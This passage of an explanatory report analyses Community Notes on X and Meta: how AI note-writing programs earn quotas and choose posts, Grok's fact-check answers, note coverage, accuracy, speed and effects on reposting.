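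Meta's claim and the 3.0% can both be right, because volunteers may write many notes about things AFP doesn't cover. The 3.0% is also not the share of all false Instagram posts that have a note, since AFP checks only a small and unusual selection. Meta also points out that its programme is newer than X's.

Mantzarlis later collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed between 4 October and 3 November 2026, just before the American midterm elections. A language model classified 1,669 of them, about a quarter, as being about American politics. Mantzarlis checked a 5% sample of the classifications and agreed with 90% of them. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis reports that some notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. Many others offered opinions or unnecessary context,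 so the number of notes overstates the number of corrections.

Outsiders can't easily study what Meta's volunteers reject. Meta's public dashboard links to about 40 displayed notes from the previous 24 hours, and Mantzarlis got the other displayed notes from a data feed behind it. Neither source includes ratings or failed notes, both of which X publishes.

### How AI programs earn the right to write notes on X

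X admitted its first AI note writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works. All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that runs X.

Members of the public can enter a program if they give it an X account with a verified email address and phone number. The program first writes practice notes, and X applies three automatic tests to the latest 50:

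- At least 95% must have working links.
- At least 98% must pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- A model scores how likely people are to find each note helpful. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of notes that X has displayed, and no more than 30% may score below the bottom twentieth.

None of these tests checks whether a note is true. A clear, neutral note with a working link could pass even if it misrepresented its source, so X relies on human raters to catch the mistake. Of the 65 accounts that started the process, 32 submitted notes for rating, and 19 of those are still active.

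Each program then gets a daily quota based on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated not helpful) / all notes

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Usually 5 to 15 |
| 5% to 10% | 15 to 50 |
| 10% to 15% | 50 to 200 |
| 15% to 20% | 200 to 500 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

If raters found 18 of a program's last 100 notes helpful and six unhelpful, and reached no decision on the rest, its hit rate is (18 − 6) / 100, or 12%. In that band the limit is 50 + 3,000 × (0.12 − 0.10), or 110 notes a day. X also calculates a rate for the last 14 days, leaving out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, and uses whichever rate is higher. A program can't write more than five times its recent daily average in a day, and if raters reject three of its last five decided notes, its limit falls to five a day.

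This standard is high compared with how human notes perform. Of the human notes with at least ten ratings or a decision, raters find 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful. An AI program with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4% and would receive the minimum allowance of five notes a day.

But the quota rewards agreement among raters, which depends on the subject as well as the quality of the note. At the display rates that Andreou and Sirivianos found, a program that wrote only about scams could write 500 notes a day, while one that wrote only about immigration could write 26, assuming raters rejected none of the notes that weren't displayed. A developer who wants a large quota therefore has a reason to avoid divisive subjects, even where the program's notes are accurate.

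### How X chooses posts for the programs

X gives the programs feeds, which are lists of posts that users have questioned. Users can press a button to request a note, and X also counts indirect signals, such as a reply asking Grok, X's AI assistant, whether a post is true. A post usually enters the largest feed first and moves into smaller ones as more people question it.

| Feed | Posts per day | What puts a post there | Median age of posts | Share of posts with displayed human notes that the feed included |
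|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | Several requests, highest demand | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | 2,308 | Several requests | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | 6,489 | One request | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect signal | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

All programs can use the smallest feed, and those with better records get the larger ones. To use the largest, a program needs at least 100 more helpful notes than unhelpful ones over 90 days, among other conditions.

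X runs its own program, the Community Writer, under the same rules. It ranks posts with a neural network that uses each post's text and its numbers of reposts, replies, likes, quotes, bookmarks and views, as well as the author's follower count and record of past notes. The network does not use data on how the post spread from account to account or which accounts reacted to it.

The network resembles a social-signal detector, but it learns to predict whether a post will get a displayed note rather than whether the post is false. A note needs about ten ratings to be displayed, so the network gives low scores to posts that few people will see. It could also learn to give low scores to false posts on subjects where raters rarely agree, although Miller and colleagues don't report testing this.

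Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the largest feed contained 682,889 posts, of which the network kept 116,649. Versions of Grok researched these and drafted notes on 76,787, but other models discarded most of the drafts. The Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and X displayed notes on 946, or about one in every 720 posts in the feed.

After submission, another model monitors the ratings and deletes notes with poor ones, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers time but complicates comparisons with human writers.

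### Who writes the notes that X displays

AI programs wrote hardly any notes in September 2025 and about half of all displayed notes by the following June.

| Period | Writers counted | Share of notes written | Share of notes displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 (R Street Institute) | 24 AI accounts | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| 2–29 June 2026 (Miller and colleagues) | X's Community Writer alone | 41% | 52% |

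The R Street Institute found that the share of notes written by AI rose from 0.2% in September to 12.7% in March. Its overall figure of 7.4% may be slightly too high, because it uses a total of 392,451 human notes, while its monthly counts of human notes add up to about 440,000. With the monthly counts, the overall AI share would be 6.7%.

Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* follows the share of displayed notes written by AI writers or by people and AI together. The second group includes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that Grok drafts these notes and contributors improve them through ratings and suggestions. Miller and colleagues left Collaborative Notes out of their June figures, so the tracker and X's paper count slightly different sets of notes. Indicator nevertheless reported a similar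 figure in a 2026 headline, with eight bots writing 50% of notes.

X itself runs most of the AI note writing. Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies election rumours and built her own AI note writer, reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that the six dominant AI writers all belong to X. Miller and colleagues write that the Community Writer uses several accounts, which is consistent with her report. X opened the system to outside developers, but its own AI writers now produce about half of the displayed notes, and X also runs the algorithm that selects them. People still supply the ratings, and X publishes the data and the program's code, so outsiders can check much of what it does.

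The AI notes seem to add to human work more than they replace it. Human writers produced between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month during the seven months R Street covered, with no clear decline. In June, 42% of the posts with displayed notes had no human note, not even a rejected one, and 30% had no AI note. The daily number of displayed notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

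Raters also judge AI notes more favorably than human ones. In R Street's data, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes. On political subjects, it displayed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes. When raters reached a decision, they found 88.8% of AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes.

The last comparison probably makes the programs look better than they are. If a program deletes a note before raters can reject it, the note never counts as a failure. Suppose raters would find 80 notes helpful and 20 unhelpful, a success rate of 80%. If the program deletes ten of the 20 in time, its rate rises to 80 out of 90, or 89%, though it wrote the same notes. R Street doesn't say how many AI notes were deleted this way. The programs also choose posts where a note is likely to succeed, while people write about whatever they like.

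### What Grok tells people who ask

Many users ask Grok in a public reply instead of waiting for a note. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. The user wanted Grok to verify something in 17.8% of them. The answers came quickly but usually reached few people beyond the person who asked.

In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 questions like "is this true?" from January and February 2026 and used a language model to sort Grok's answers. Across 24,439 posts, Grok judged 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20.0% and declined to judge the rest. Among posts with a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. If Grok's verdicts are reasonably accurate, people who doubt a post on X may be wrong to doubt it about as often as they are right.

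There is little evidence on how accurate these systems are. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The fact-checkers' disagreement suggests that many of the posts had no obvious verdict, so Grok was not necessarily wrong when it disagreed with them. X has released newer versions of Grok since the study.

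Wack and Warren compared a sample of Grok's later verdicts with those of Perplexity, another AI system that searches the web. Where Perplexity could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. But two systems that search the same web pages can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a person who has investigated the claim.

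Readers would find many of the answers hard to check, because only 30.4% named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no support. By contrast, every AI-written note in R Street's data had at least one link.

The language model classified 24.4% of the questions to Grok as rhetorical or not questions, since people sometimes tag Grok to mock the person who posted. Leaving these out hardly changed the share of "true" verdicts. However, X treats questions to Grok as a sign that a post may need a note, so mockery could also help put a post in the largest feed.

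### How many posts get a note

Published coverage figures range from 3% to 26%, largely because each one describes a different set of posts.

| Platform | Posts in the sample | Share with a displayed note |
|---|---|---|
| X | 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election (Center for Countering Digital Hate) | 26% |
| X | Posts that AFP's American bureau checked from April 2025 to September 2026 (Mantzarlis) | 20.5% |
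| X | About 188 posts with false claims about the 2026 midterms (NewsGuard) | 6.9% |
| X | 29,294 posts that users asked Grok about in January and February 2026 (Wack and Warren) | 3.3% |
| Instagram | Posts that AFP's American bureau checked from April 2025 to September 2026 (Mantzarlis) | 3.0% |

The first row comes from Fortune (2024), which reported that X had not displayed accurate notes on 209 of the 283 posts.

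News reports differ on what the NewsGuard figure measures. AFP quotes NewsGuard as saying that X failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the midterms. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) makes clear that this is a percentage of sampled posts. Thirteen posts had notes, and if those were 6.9% of the sample, it contained 188 or 189 posts. The failure rate is lower when counted by claim, since NewsGuard tracked 27 false claims and posts spreading 23 of them, or 85%, went unflagged. Elon Musk, X's owner, had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

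The 3.3% in Wack and Warren's data is not a failure rate, because Grok judged about half of the posts true and true posts don't need a correction. Grok judged about 9,260 of the posts false, and X displayed notes on 968 posts in the whole sample. Even if Grok had judged all 968 of those posts false, only about one in ten of the posts it judged false would have had a note.

Contributors were more likely to write notes on popular posts. The 15.6% of posts with at least one draft note had 33.6% of all the likes. But posts with a displayed note had only 5.3% of the likes, so most of the popular posts with a draft note were still waiting for agreement or had failed to get it.

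Community Notes on X sometimes go undisplayed because raters disagree, even when contributors have written many of them. In June 2026, a false rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Contributors wrote about fifty notes to correct it. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that X displayed none of them, because raters could not agree even on facts that anyone could check.

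AI writers can produce more drafts in such cases, but they can't make raters agree. They may also struggle to find the facts. DiResta found that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and that election officials often explain an incident on social platforms that her program can't read. The program then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to report the same information.

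### How quickly notes appear and what they do to sharing

Grok usually answers within seconds, while a note takes hours. R Street measured how long raters took to first reach a decision after a note was written. The median was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

These times leave out the wait before anybody writes the note. If a post takes three hours to enter the largest feed and its note then needs six hours of rating, the post has been up for nine hours by the time rating ends. AI writers shorten the wait for a note to be written. When the Community Writer and somebody else both wrote about a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time, not counting notes it later deleted. Some delays are much longer. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) describes a note that took twelve days to appear on a misleading vaccine post.

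Once a note is visible, people share the post less. Estimates of the size of the effect vary:

- up to 34% fewer reposts in a test on Twitter itself, according to *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025)
- 46% fewer in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*
- 62.0% less spread in Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*.

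Chuai and colleagues had the largest sample, with 237,677 cascades and more than 431 million reposts. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in reposting after a note appears with the change over the same period on similar posts without a visible note. This removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups, but it can still overstate the effect of notes if they tend to appear just as interest in a post is fading faster than usual.

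They also found that a note raised the odds of the author deleting the post by 103.4%. If 5% of authors would have deleted their posts without a note, about 10% would with one.

Notes reduce a post's total spread much less than its later spread, since they can't undo earlier sharing. Suppose a post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and a note appears after the first 750. If the note cuts the remaining 250 by 61%, it prevents about 150 reposts, or 15% of the total. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) reports similar figures from what appears to be the journal version of the same study. Notes reduced later spread by 61.2% but total engagement across the system by only 14.9%, and had less effect on political posts and on posts by prominent accounts.

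### Why low coverage is not low accuracy

Coverage is the share of false posts that have a note, and accuracy is the share of notes that are right. Suppose a platform has 1,000 false posts and displays notes on 70 of them, plus two notes on true posts. Its coverage is only 7%, but 97% of its notes are on false posts. Displaying every draft note could raise coverage to 50%, but accuracy would probably fall.

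The direct evidence on accuracy is good but narrow. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. There are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, so the figure may not apply to breaking news or election rumours. Nobody appears to have published a similar check of a large sample of AI-written notes.

In R Street's data, raters who found a note unhelpful gave "incorrect" as a reason for 31.9% of AI notes and 31.6% of human ones. Their most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need one (50.6%, compared with 42.4% for human notes). These ratings are indirect evidence, but they suggest that the programs make about as many factual mistakes as people and are worse at judging when to correct something.

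Draft notes on X are less reliable than displayed notes and can also do harm. CJR reports that one draft wrongly dated an October 2025 MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. X never displayed the note to the public, but people shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the error in a tweet he later deleted.

Low coverage can also mislead readers, who may take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is true. Wack and Warren cite a 2020 experiment in which labels on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones. X can't use notes to confirm true posts, because its rules allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading. In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors wrote 2,981 notes in support of posts, none of which X could display.

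### False posts that nobody flags

All these coverage figures are based on posts that somebody had already noticed. A fact-checker had picked them, a user had questioned them or a company had searched for a known falsehood. A false post that convinces everyone who sees it may prompt no request, draft note or question to Grok, and then it won't appear in any of the samples.

X's own data show that its warning signals miss some misleading posts. More than a quarter of the posts on which X displayed a human-written note never entered even the largest feed, although a single indirect signal is enough to put a post there. Those posts are known only because a volunteer wrote about them, and the data do not include posts that both the volunteers and the feeds missed.

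Researchers sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how much both have missed. Suppose fact-checkers debunk 200 false posts, Community Notes covers 1,000, and 40 posts are on both lists. Community Notes then covers 20% of the fact-checkers' list. If the two groups choose posts independently, its 1,000 posts should also be about 20% of all false posts, for a total of about 5,000.

On social platforms, fact-checkers and volunteers do not choose posts independently. Both favour posts that are spreading widely, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimate too low. Where they prefer different subjects, as they seem to on Instagram, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. The two lists alone are not enough to tell which error is larger.

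A better estimate would need a random sample of posts, chosen without regard to requests, notes or engagement, that people check by hand. The sample would have to be large, because if one post in 1,000 is false, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten false posts. Sampling in proportion to views would show how much false content people see, but outsiders would need the platform's help to draw such a sample. X publishes its notes and ratings but not a list of everything people saw, and the posts in its largest feed account for only 8.1% of views.
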